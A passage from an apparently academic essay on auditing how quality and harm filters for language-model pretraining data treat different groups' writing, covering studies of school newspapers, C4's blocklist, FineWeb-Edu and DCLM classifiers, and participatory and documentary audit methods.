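At a rate of 70 per cent, the margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for 2,500 pages and 18 points for 25 pages. The true margin is wider if many of the pages come from one site. If an auditor tests 40 groups, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an average of two will look mistreated even if the filter treats every group alike. The groups that intersectional scholars worry about most are often the ones with the fewest pages, so an auditor may need to collect more of their writing before running the test.

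The auditor also has to decide who belongs to which group, which is especially hard for race. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object that computer scientists treat race as a fixed personal attribute, when it is a product of history and institutions and can be measured in several ways. They distinguish how people describe their race in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race others perceive, the race people think others perceive, and physical features such as skin colour. Perceived race can be based on appearance alone or on language, accent and surname. These measures can disagree about the same person, and each suits different questions. For example, self-described identity suits studies of voting, while the race a landlord perceives suits studies of housing discrimination.

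Researchers often don't know which measure of race they have. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica's journalists used racial labels from a Florida sheriff's office to report that the program's risk scores differed for Black and white defendants. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned the labels.

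Few web pages state the author's race. An auditor who guesses it from dialect measures something close to the race a listener would perceive. This is reasonable for testing whether a filter penalises a way of writing, as in audits of African American Language. But an auditor can't use it to estimate how much of Black authors' writing survives in general, because many Black authors write most of their pages in standard English.

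Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to study the effects of racism rather than the effects of race. An auditor applying this to a filter would check whether its reference texts and thresholds caused a gap before looking for a cause in the people whose writing is missing. This is good advice as long as the auditor still checks ordinary explanations such as spam.

### Asking the people concerned

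Neither comparison measures how a corpus portrays anyone. A corpus might contain a million pages about a religious minority, nearly all written by hostile outsiders, and the minority would still look well represented in a count by topic. Its members would quickly notice the problem. Hanna and colleagues, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, therefore recommend starting from descriptions of injustice by the people who suffer it.

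D'Ignazio's work with activists who record feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, shows what such people can contribute. Together they set out to build a classifier to find news reports of these killings. The activists resisted full automation because they thought no definition of feminicide could hold everywhere, and because they saw reading each case as a way of honouring the dead. D'Ignazio could not have learned of either objection from numbers alone. Jo and Gebru give another example, Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities catalogue their own materials in their own terms and mark what is sensitive and who may see it.

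An auditor of a training corpus would show members of a group samples of text by and about them and ask what is wrong or missing. The auditor needs readable text, money to pay participants, and enough trust for them to speak frankly. Participants who see only the surviving text can't judge what a filter removed, but they may know of a forum or local newspaper that should be in the corpus. The auditor can then look it up in Common Crawl's index.

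The answers depend on whom the auditor asks. A few articulate volunteers may not speak for people who stayed away, and members of a group disagree with one another. A majority vote would discard the views of minorities within the group. Klein and D'Ignazio, who favour participation, cite a warning by Mona Sloane and colleagues that it "is not a design fix for machine learning". Participation can be tokenistic, badly funded or too late to change anything. Pretraining makes lateness a particular problem because it is so expensive that small groups have little chance to take part early. The activists helped decide what their classifier should do, but people who judge a finished corpus can usually only complain about it.

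### Reading the documents

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose to study the people who build datasets instead of the people in them. They call this a genealogy, after the philosopher Michel Foucault's histories of how practices that now seem natural came about. They ask how a dataset's developers justify their decisions, what conditions they worked under, how other researchers came to treat the dataset as authoritative, and what routines govern such work today. They would read the published papers, interview the developers and observe laboratories.

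Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that changed the course of computer vision. For *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues read fifteen papers, talks, slide decks and articles, most of them by ImageNet's creators. The creators described raw image search results as only 10 per cent accurate, which assumes that each picture has a correct label. They paid some 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to verify labels quickly, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their papers don't say what the workers earned.

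This kind of reading gives evidence of purposes and assumptions that survival rates can't. A corpus developer's paper may show that a threshold was chosen to meet a size target, as it was for *The Pile*. But the reader depends on what people wrote down. The ImageNet study includes nothing by the workers who labelled the pictures, partly because hardly any such texts exist, so it repeats an omission it criticises.

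Readers can also read too much into silence. The study calls the creators' silence about the workers "structural", yet it also notes that papers in the field commonly leave out such details. The omission is therefore good evidence of the field's habits but not of what this team thought. Jo and Gebru take a similar risk with WebText when they make sensible guesses about motives that OpenAI never stated, such as low cost and the likelihood that nobody would ask it to justify using Reddit.

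Archivists leave better evidence because they record both what they hold and how they chose it. Jo and Gebru found that the Hoover archives in California make these choices at four levels: a mission statement, a collecting policy, an appraisal of each collection, and a review of folders or single documents, during which staff may discard items as private or irrelevant. Jo and Gebru recommend that dataset developers also record what they exclude. They concede that this would be expensive at the scale of machine learning, and that careful selection gives power to those who select.

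Kjær and colleagues had the fullest access of anyone discussed here, because they read their own emails. In January 2019 they set up software at a Danish university to collect tweets about medicinal cannabis. Within a month it broke down and lost several weeks of tweets. They traced the fault to a period before their project began, when other research and teaching had filled the server's disk and corrupted the database. A longer gap followed in the summer, and in total almost three months of tweets from the first year were missing. They could not recover them.

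With only about 900 tweets in a year and a half, a blank day could mean that the software had failed or that nobody had used the hashtag. The finished dataset looks the same in both cases. Only the emails and the server's history could help tell them apart, and even these often left the cause unclear. Web crawls pose the same problem, since a site may be absent because it blocked the crawler, was offline that day or had too few other sites linking to it.

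Borrowing from Jacques Derrida, Kjær and colleagues compare absent data to ghosts that researchers should learn to live with, and they reject the idea that gaps make data good or bad. The second claim is hard to accept, because the gap is a defect for anyone who wants to know whether the debate went quiet that summer. More usefully, they wrote programs that warned them when data collection stopped. A dated log of these warnings would at least distinguish many collection failures from real silences in the debate.

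### Do the methods find what they set out to find?

A sceptic could say that these methods are circular. Data feminism starts from the premise that power is unequal and that data reflect it. A researcher who holds that premise then chooses the group, the reference population, the filter and the passages to quote, and so is very likely to find an exclusion. The theory also seems able to explain any result, because a researcher can say that developers have neglected a group if it is scarce in a corpus and exposed it to surveillance if it is plentiful.

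The usual reply is that every researcher works from a social position and a set of commitments, together called positionality. Haraway's argument applies to the engineer who calls a filter neutral as much as to the filter's critics, and the critics at least tend to declare their positionality. Hanna and colleagues point to public health researchers who do this as part of anti-racist practice. A declaration helps readers see which choices to check, but it doesn't correct them. An auditor who openly expects to find racism can still pick the one reference population that produces that finding.

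A better defence separates the auditor's question from the result she gets. Her position may well explain why she tests a filter on the writing of immigrant women when nobody else has thought to, but it doesn't determine how many of their pages the filter keeps. This defence works only for procedures that could have given the opposite result.

Both numerical comparisons can show no gap, if the representation ratio is 1 or the retention rates are equal, within the margin of error, in every crossed group. For the result to count, the auditor has to fix the groups, the reference population and the size of gap that matters before looking at the data, and has to publish the comparisons that showed no gap. A small sample that shows no gap is not a negative result, since it may be too small to detect one.

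Auditors who consult members of a group can design the test so that it is able to find no problem. One way is to mix kept and discarded pages, hide which is which, and ask people how well each page represents them. If they rate the two sets alike, the filter has not made the portrayal worse by their standards. If auditors instead ask an open question about what is wrong with a corpus, people will nearly always name something.

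Reading documents is the least protected of these methods. Denton and colleagues say they let themes emerge from the texts instead of imposing a structure in advance. This guards against forcing a text into ready-made categories, but not against selective reading. A search for values in general will always succeed, because every design document records some purpose. A search with a narrower question can find nothing. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and others of 13 places in the United States that had developed predictive policing systems. The survey could have found no systems that used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, but it found them in nine of the 13 places. Someone reading a corpus developer's papers could similarly ask whether the team tested its filter on any dialect before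 using it, and the papers might show that it had.

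## Whose writing do quality filters keep?

Two teams, publishing in 2022 and 2024, ran large-scale tests of whether quality filters treat different groups' writing differently. They tested filters from the years of GPT-3 and its immediate successors, so their figures are dated. The classifiers that developers use today have had much less testing of this kind.

### School newspapers

Few web pages record much about their authors, so Gururangan and colleagues studied one kind of writing from many kinds of places. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high-school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019, and scored them with their rebuilt GPT-3 filter. They then matched the schools to official figures for enrolment, local house prices, the share of local adults with a degree and the share of county residents living in rural areas.

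A regression on 968 of the schools estimated how much each factor adds to a school's average score when the others stay fixed. Assuming the score runs from 0 to 100, articles from a wholly rural county scored 6.9 points lower than articles from a wholly urban one. A score one point higher went with 17 percentage points more graduates, a doubling of house prices, or roughly a quadrupling of enrolment. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which isn't what we would expect if the filter simply favoured wealthier schools.

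These effects are each modest, but they add up. One hypothetical school is in a half-rural county where 20 per cent of adults have degrees. Another has four times as many pupils and is in a wholly urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and houses cost four times as much. The regression predicts a gap of about nine points between the two schools.

GPT-3's filter kept pages at random, favouring those with higher scores, and a strict setting can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in whose writing remains. If a typical article scores 0.25 at the first school and 0.34 at the second, and α, which sets the filter's strictness, is 3, their chances of being kept are 18.7 and 21.9 per cent. The second school's article is then 17 per cent more likely to be kept. With α at 9, the chances fall to 0.65 and 1.04 per cent, and the second school's advantage grows to 61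 per cent.

All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Much of the rest may come from what the pupils wrote about. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. The main regression on schools did not include topic. If pupils in wealthy suburbs write more about elections than pupils in small towns do, some of the apparent effect of wealth is an effect of topic.

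A developer might also answer that the articles from wealthier places are simply better. Gururangan and colleagues therefore checked the filter against three other standards of merit:

- They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference.
- They scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The exam question mattered far more, since essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays about whether to travel in a group.
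- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

The sample of news articles was so large that any real difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable outlets must be small. The score is evidently a poor measure of accuracy and not a much better measure of essay-writing skill. But nobody graded the school articles, so the tests don't show whether the articles from higher-scoring schools were also better written.

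### Websites that describe their owners

Many websites have an "about" page where the owner says who they are. For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million such sites from Common Crawl and used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran another randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters: four classifiers like GPT-3's with different reference texts, the Wikipedia perplexity filter, a set of rules of thumb from DeepMind's Gopher model, and four language identifiers.

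For most of the filters that score pages, they simulated a strict cut-off that keeps only the top 10 per cent of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10 per cent. If occupation made no difference, the strict cut-off would keep about 10 per cent of each occupation's pages and the lenient one would remove about 10 per cent. The table gives the percentages for the two most extreme occupations or roles for each classifier.

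| Reference text | Kept most often by the strict cut-off | Removed most often by the lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mixture | correspondents 38, game developers 37 | home inspectors 33, realtors 24 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | game developers 43, game designers 39 | home inspectors 31, residential specialists 27 |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondents 32, mayors 30 | quilters 25, home inspectors 24 |
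| Wikipedia itself | laureates 35, sopranos 33 | wedding planners 21, home inspectors 20 |

Which people a quality filter favours depends on its reference text. Filters based on Reddit's links favour people who make games, and those based on Wikipedia favour the kinds of people who have Wikipedia articles. Filters also favour some topics over others. With GPT-3's mixture as the reference text, 27 per cent of pages from news and media sites scored in the top tenth, and 21 per cent of pages from sites about homes scored in the bottom tenth.

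The Gopher rules use fixed thresholds and no reference text, but they also removed pages unevenly. They rejected 47 per cent of pages from one group of fashion sites but 19 per cent from legal sites, and 42 per cent of jewellery designers' pages but 16 per cent of counsellors'. Lucy and colleagues read some of the rejected pages and found product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. A text-only model can learn little from such pages, but removing them leaves trades whose work is mainly visual underrepresented in the corpus.

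Some results were unexpected. The team had predicted that organisations would do better than individuals because they can afford editors, but the Gopher rules removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Nearly all the other filters also favoured individuals, even within the same topic. A country's scores were not significantly related to its gross domestic product. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored only slightly lower on the classifiers and the perplexity filter.

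When the team put the characteristics into one regression, topic generally affected the quality classifiers more than region or whether the owner was an individual. A home inspector's page therefore seems to be filtered out mostly because of its subject. The team did not try to infer race or gender. It also ran each filter alone, so the figures don't show what a whole pipeline would keep.

### English that does not count as English

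Regional differences were small under the Gopher rules, which removed 31 per cent of pages from Eastern Asia and 26 per cent from Northern Europe. Some language identifiers produced larger differences. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed another identifier's test for English. Pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after the team adjusted for topic and length.

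Lucy and colleagues found two causes. The identifiers mislabeled some English passages as another language, especially passages full of foreign names, and other pages really did mix languages or repeat the same text in translation. They cite earlier work, including Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), on the wider problem that language identifiers confuse similar languages and make mistakes on text unlike their training examples. A wrong label can remove a page from one language's corpus and add it to another's, where it doesn't belong.

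This exclusion is easier to call an error than a judgement of worth. A developer who wants English text and discards English text from Singapore has failed by her own standard. But developers also choose to assign each page a single language, and that choice loses more text in places where people routinely write in two.

Filters for image-caption pairs can also favour English. To build the DataComp dataset, developers used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on English captions, to score how well each caption fits its image, and kept the top 30 per cent. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this on 12.8 million pairs in *Who's in and who's out?*. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 48 per cent of the English ones passed, a higher rate than for any other language. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Among some 11,000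 images with a single face, software labelled 42 per cent more faces male than female before filtering and 64 per cent more afterwards. However, images that the team's method grouped as white passed less often than those it grouped as Black or Latino. All these labels come from software guesses or keyword matches, not from the people shown.

### The classifiers now in use

No published audit appears to compare how often the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier keeps writing by rich and poor people, or by people in different occupations. Researchers have continued to audit harm filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four of them in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. But Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still cite the 2022 study of school newspapers when they say that developers' values can enter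 quality filters.

The best evidence on the newer classifiers concerns topics and formats. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started with 200 billion tokens of web text that had already been filtered with simple rules and deduplicated. They sorted it into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They then selected the 30 billion tokens that each classifier scored highest. The table shows the percentage of the text in some of these categories.

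| Category | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

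These shares also imply retention rates. Each classifier kept about 15 per cent of the text overall, so

retention rate of a category ≈ 15 per cent × (share after ÷ share before)

By this calculation, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 58 per cent of the text on science and technology and 3 per cent of the text on entertainment. DCLM's classifier kept 31 and 16 per cent, respectively. It also kept 22 per cent of comment sections, well above its average, while FineWeb-Edu's kept 8 per cent.

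DCLM's figures contradict the general claim that quality filters push out informal writing. Critics have to make that claim about a particular filter, and it fits FineWeb-Edu's much better. Even for FineWeb-Edu, the figures don't directly show who wrote the text. Young people may well write more than their share of the text about games, but nobody has matched these pages to their writers.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to predict how educational a language model would rate a page, on a scale from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether it responds to style as well as substance. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information the same, then scored both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and between 6 and 7 per cent of the pages crossed the usual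 threshold of 3 only after the rewrite. Two Nvidia classifiers were, on average, more sensitive to the change in style.

This is close to the comparison needed to show bias, because the style changes while the content stays roughly the same. It is imperfect because a rewrite may also remove clutter and make a page easier to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked master's students to grade 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

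Developers are now extending these classifiers beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) translates a sample of text in 100 languages into English, scores the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trains new classifiers to predict those scores from the original text. A Turkish page then scores well if an English classifier would have given its translation a high score, so the English classifiers' bias toward certain subjects probably carries over. Developers check such tools, but they don't compare results by author. The checks in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) include reading the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples and training a small model on the filtered text.

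Auditing filters by region may soon be easier. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to attach region labels to 7.9 billion of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They warn that the labels are weak evidence of where an author lives. The labels cover only documents that passed the corpora's own filters. An auditor could still run another classifier, such as FineWeb-Edu's, on the labelled documents and compare how much it keeps from each region.

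### Does a lower score show a value judgement?

The strong reading of "cooked" requires a definite choice, an uneven effect and a judgement about which writing is worth having. GPT-3's filter meets all three conditions to some degree. Its developers chose particular reference texts, other texts would have favoured other writers, and the developers called the result "high-quality" without explaining what they meant.

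Gururangan and colleagues go further and argue that the filter reinforces a "language ideology", a set of mostly unspoken beliefs about language, in which text by wealthy, urban and educated authors is worth more. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the filter, which has no information about the author, favors subjects and styles that people in wealthier places use somewhat more often. The developers valued a kind of text, and this affected some groups of people more than others. The effect can still matter to those people, but it isn't evidence that anyone ranked them.

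There is also a technical reason not to treat the reference text as the developers' ideal. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a perfect classifier trained on equal amounts of reference and web text gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference text and in the ordinary web. The score depends on the ratio between them. Suppose that one style accounts for 2 per cent of the reference text and 4 per cent of the web, and another for 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The first scores 0.33 and the second 0.91, although the first is twice as common in the reference text. A page can lose simply because many people on the web write that way.

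In their experiments, stricter filtering generally raised small models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. Yet the strictest filters often made the models worse at predicting the reference text as a whole. The researchers conclude that filtering works by removing noisy pages and doesn't make the training text resemble the reference. This weakens the complaint that developers are trying to turn the web into Wikipedia. But the ratio can still penalise ordinary conversational writing along with the noise.

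### The benchmark defence

Developers can reply that they don't need a theory of good writing. They train the same model on differently filtered text, test each version on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and keep the filter that produces the best scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that DCLM's filter raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the score rose from 54.6 to 63.1. Scores fell slightly on four of the other nine benchmarks.

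This reply replaces a value choice about text with one about benchmarks, because somebody has to decide what to test. Wettig and colleagues estimated the best mixture of topics for two common tests. For MMLU, the estimate was 26.3 per cent science and technology and 1.1 per cent home and hobbies. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity, the figures were 2.3 and 16.5 per cent. A developer who cares about HellaSwag would therefore keep much of the writing that a developer who cares about MMLU discards. In Wettig and colleagues' models, filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 34.3 per cent and lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0.

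High scores on a few benchmarks don't guarantee a generally better model. The 2025 study on matching data to tasks selected pages similar to questions from the ten benchmarks. The average score on those ten rose to 66.5, but on 39 other tests the model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for one trained on DCLM's selection.

Filters can also favour pages that contain test questions. In an experiment in *Gaperon* (2025), DCLM's classifier ranked every sample from MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5 per cent of a web corpus. If a developer keeps only that 5 per cent, a leaked question becomes about 20 times as common in the training text, and a higher score may partly reflect memorisation. Leaked questions probably don't explain most of the gains, though. In the study on matching data to tasks, removing pages that overlapped with test questions lowered the average score of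 the study's own method by only 0.2 points.

The defence is strongest when the filter removes pages that hardly anyone would want a model to learn from, such as garbled text and lists of keywords. It also works when a developer states the model's purpose and the benchmarks measure how well the model serves it. Someone building a model to answer medical questions can reasonably prefer medical articles to game reviews, and can say so. A critic who wants a filter changed should be willing to report any resulting loss in capability, since a corpus that represents more people but produces a much less capable model may serve those people badly.

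It is weaker as a defence of any particular exclusion, because models trained on quite different selections can score equally well. When the same study selected pages for their similarity to the 39 other tests, the model averaged 65.0 on the ten benchmarks, almost the same as with DCLM's filter. Yet the two methods agreed on only 32 per cent of the documents in their top tenths. A developer choosing between them could consider whose writing each one keeps and lose almost nothing in benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues found something similar when they fixed the share of each topic and format in advance and used the classifiers only to choose pages within each category. The average score with the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 54.2 to 56.2 per cent, though they had set the shares to suit MMLU and HellaSwag.

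Developers can also filter less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) adapted DCLM's classifier for its web text but set an extremely low threshold, so the classifier removed only noisy pages. Larger models seem to need less filtering. In the study on matching data to tasks, the best share of the pool to keep rose from 3 to 30 per cent as the available compute grew a thousandfold. A developer who tests a strict filter on a small model may therefore discard much writing that a larger model could have used.

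## Whose words do harm filters remove?

Google's developers built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, discarding pages with a blocklist from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock pictures. Shutterstock uses the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), to keep rude words out of its search and recommendation suggestions. The company calls the contents subjective and says it chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question is sensible for a picture library, but the resulting list includes "sex", a word that also appears in medical papers and discrimination law.

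Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 with and without the blocklist applied, so anyone can examine what the list removed. The corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of those that stayed. This is probably because a single listed word is enough to remove a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

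Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, which held 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, and the team did not report what share of the documents those clusters held, so the remaining 69 per cent cannot all be counted as harmless.

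They also measured how strongly removal went with 22 patterns for identity terms, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information. For a given term it is

PMI = log( p(removed | term) / p(removed) )

which is above zero if the list removes pages that mention the term more often than it removes pages in general. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than racial and ethnic terms. A high score could simply mean that pornographic sites use these words a great deal, so the team read a random sample of 50 documents. They judged 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. By this reading, most of the removed pages were of the kind the list targets, and a sizeable minority were not. With so few documents, each percentage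 has a margin of error of more than ten points.

The list also misses a lot of toxic text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a different list of offensive terms found toxic language in only 0.01 per cent of C4's documents, while a classifier marked 5.75 per cent as toxic. The classifier surely makes mistakes too, and it counts a whole document as toxic if it flags one sentence. Still, a blocklist can't detect hate expressed in ordinary words.

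### Text about a group and text by a group

Text about a group is not necessarily written by its members. A page that mentions lesbians might be written by a lesbian, a pornographer or a hostile preacher, while a lesbian engineer's page about bridges might not mention lesbians at all. A filter could remove most text about lesbians without removing any written by them. The claim that a filter silences a group therefore needs evidence about who wrote the text. Evidence about mentions supports a different complaint, that the training data contains less text about the group or a skewed selection of it.

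Dodge and colleagues used identity terms to measure text about groups. For text written by members of those groups, they used dialect, because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out each author's identity. A model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data estimated which variety of English each page resembled. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, and 32 per cent of those the model labelled Hispanic-aligned English. It removed 6.2 per cent of the pages in white-aligned English.

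These are large gaps, but the blocklist explains little of the scarcity of AAL in C4. Only 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus, or about 256,000 documents, counts as AAL. If these are the 58 per cent that the blocklist left in, there were about 440,000 before it ran, or 0.11 per cent of the corpus at that stage. Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, from what people put on the web, what Common Crawl copied, and C4's rules on length, punctuation and language.

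The dialect labels are also uncertain, since a model trained on tweets may misjudge longer and more formal pages. The test is partly circular too, because the blocklist includes a respelled racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly term. A page containing that word is probably more likely to be labelled AAL, and the filter is certain to remove it. So the 42 per cent partly reflects the blocking of a few words, although that makes the loss no smaller for people who use them.

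### What developers report

C4's blocklist is one of several filtering methods. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English language models, found mostly through public model rankings, and sorted the methods relevant to harmful text into eight kinds.

| Strategy | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on sources that researchers trust | BERT, on Wikipedia and books |
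| Document seeding | Collect pages that a rule picks out, such as links upvoted on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble reference text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a model labels toxic | Dolma, Qwen |
| Rules | Remove text that contains listed words | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Remove pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| People in the loop | Have people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM |
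| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy on harmful content | Gemini |

The reports for ten more models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no strategy. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are other developers' models with further training, so the omission is unsurprising. The omissions for the other eight are more informative.

Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a rise and fall in openness. Developers of the earliest models did not discuss harmful text. A second group published their filters, and sometimes the filtered and unfiltered data. Most of the later reports follow standard documentation templates but give little detail. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", which is too vague for anyone to reconstruct a word list or a threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier link the change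 to a shift of interest towards making models safe after pretraining. Their newest examples date from 2024, so the survey can't show whether the trend has continued.

They single out Dolma's developers for checking their toxicity classifier on different varieties of English. *Dolma* also discloses more than most papers about its thresholds. At a cut-off of 0.4, the classifiers for harmful content removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the web text. At 0.0004, they removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent, and small models trained on the remaining text generally did better on tests. The developers still chose 0.4 because they needed enough tokens. As with *The Pile*, a size target determined how much text was removed. An audit of this classifier at 0.4 may therefore reveal little about whose text it would remove at 0.0004, where it removes about five times as much.

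### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on text from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each and used software to find people's names. They matched the names with a database that lists the gender and origin of 10.8 million people, drawn mainly from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

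The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
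| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on web text | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The five harm filters nearly always removed more text about women than about men of the same origin. The exception was Perspective, which removed hardly any text and treated post-colonial men and women alike. Origin made no consistent difference. The blocklist removed less text about post-colonial people than about Western people of the same gender, while the slur list removed more.

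Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists, but replacing them with classifiers wouldn't necessarily close the gap between how often text about men and text about women is removed. The blocklist removed text about Western women 1.8 times as often as text about Western men, while the ratio for the classifier profanity-check was 4.2. The classifiers did much less damage overall because they removed so little text.

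The two quality filters had the opposite effect and removed more text about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier give this result less weight because these filters are bad at finding harmful text, so the loss of text about men isn't a side effect of removing harm. They are right about the filters, since the one based on web text kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69.3 per cent of those a harm filter had flagged. But a developer who wants to know how often a corpus mentions women has to count the effect of every filter.

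The largest imbalance between men and women existed before any filter ran. In an average unfiltered sample, about 21.5 per cent of the mentions were of women, or nearly four mentions of men for every mention of a woman. If the percentages in the table apply equally to mentions, the blocklist lowers women's share to 21.2 per cent, and the quality filter based on web text raises it to 24.7 per cent. The study's conclusion that filtering increases the underrepresentation of women therefore holds for most of the harm filters it tested, but not for the quality filters. A pipeline that uses both kinds could easily end with a higher share of mentions of women than it started with.

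Some of the text about women that the harm filters removed was pornography. Among Western women in the flagged sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The men's occupations hardly changed. The blocklist is meant to remove pornography, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that the loss isn't necessarily bad. Other matches look like mistakes. The blocklist's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's name, and the slur list's included the phrase "married to".

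The classifiers seldom flagged the same sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who swapped one for the other would filter out largely different sentences, though both tools nominally remove toxic text.

All these figures concern people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata has more entries for men than for women and more for Westerners than for others. The figures don't show what happens to text about ordinary people, who appear in most writing as "my sister" or "the Somali family next door". They also don't show anything about the people who wrote the text.

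### Four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues extended the test to words for genders and nationalities. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, models that check what people type into a deployed chatbot and what it answers. Guardrails don't remove anything from a corpus, but if both kinds of system flag mentions of the same group, the group may be scarce in the training text and conversations that mention it may then be refused more often.

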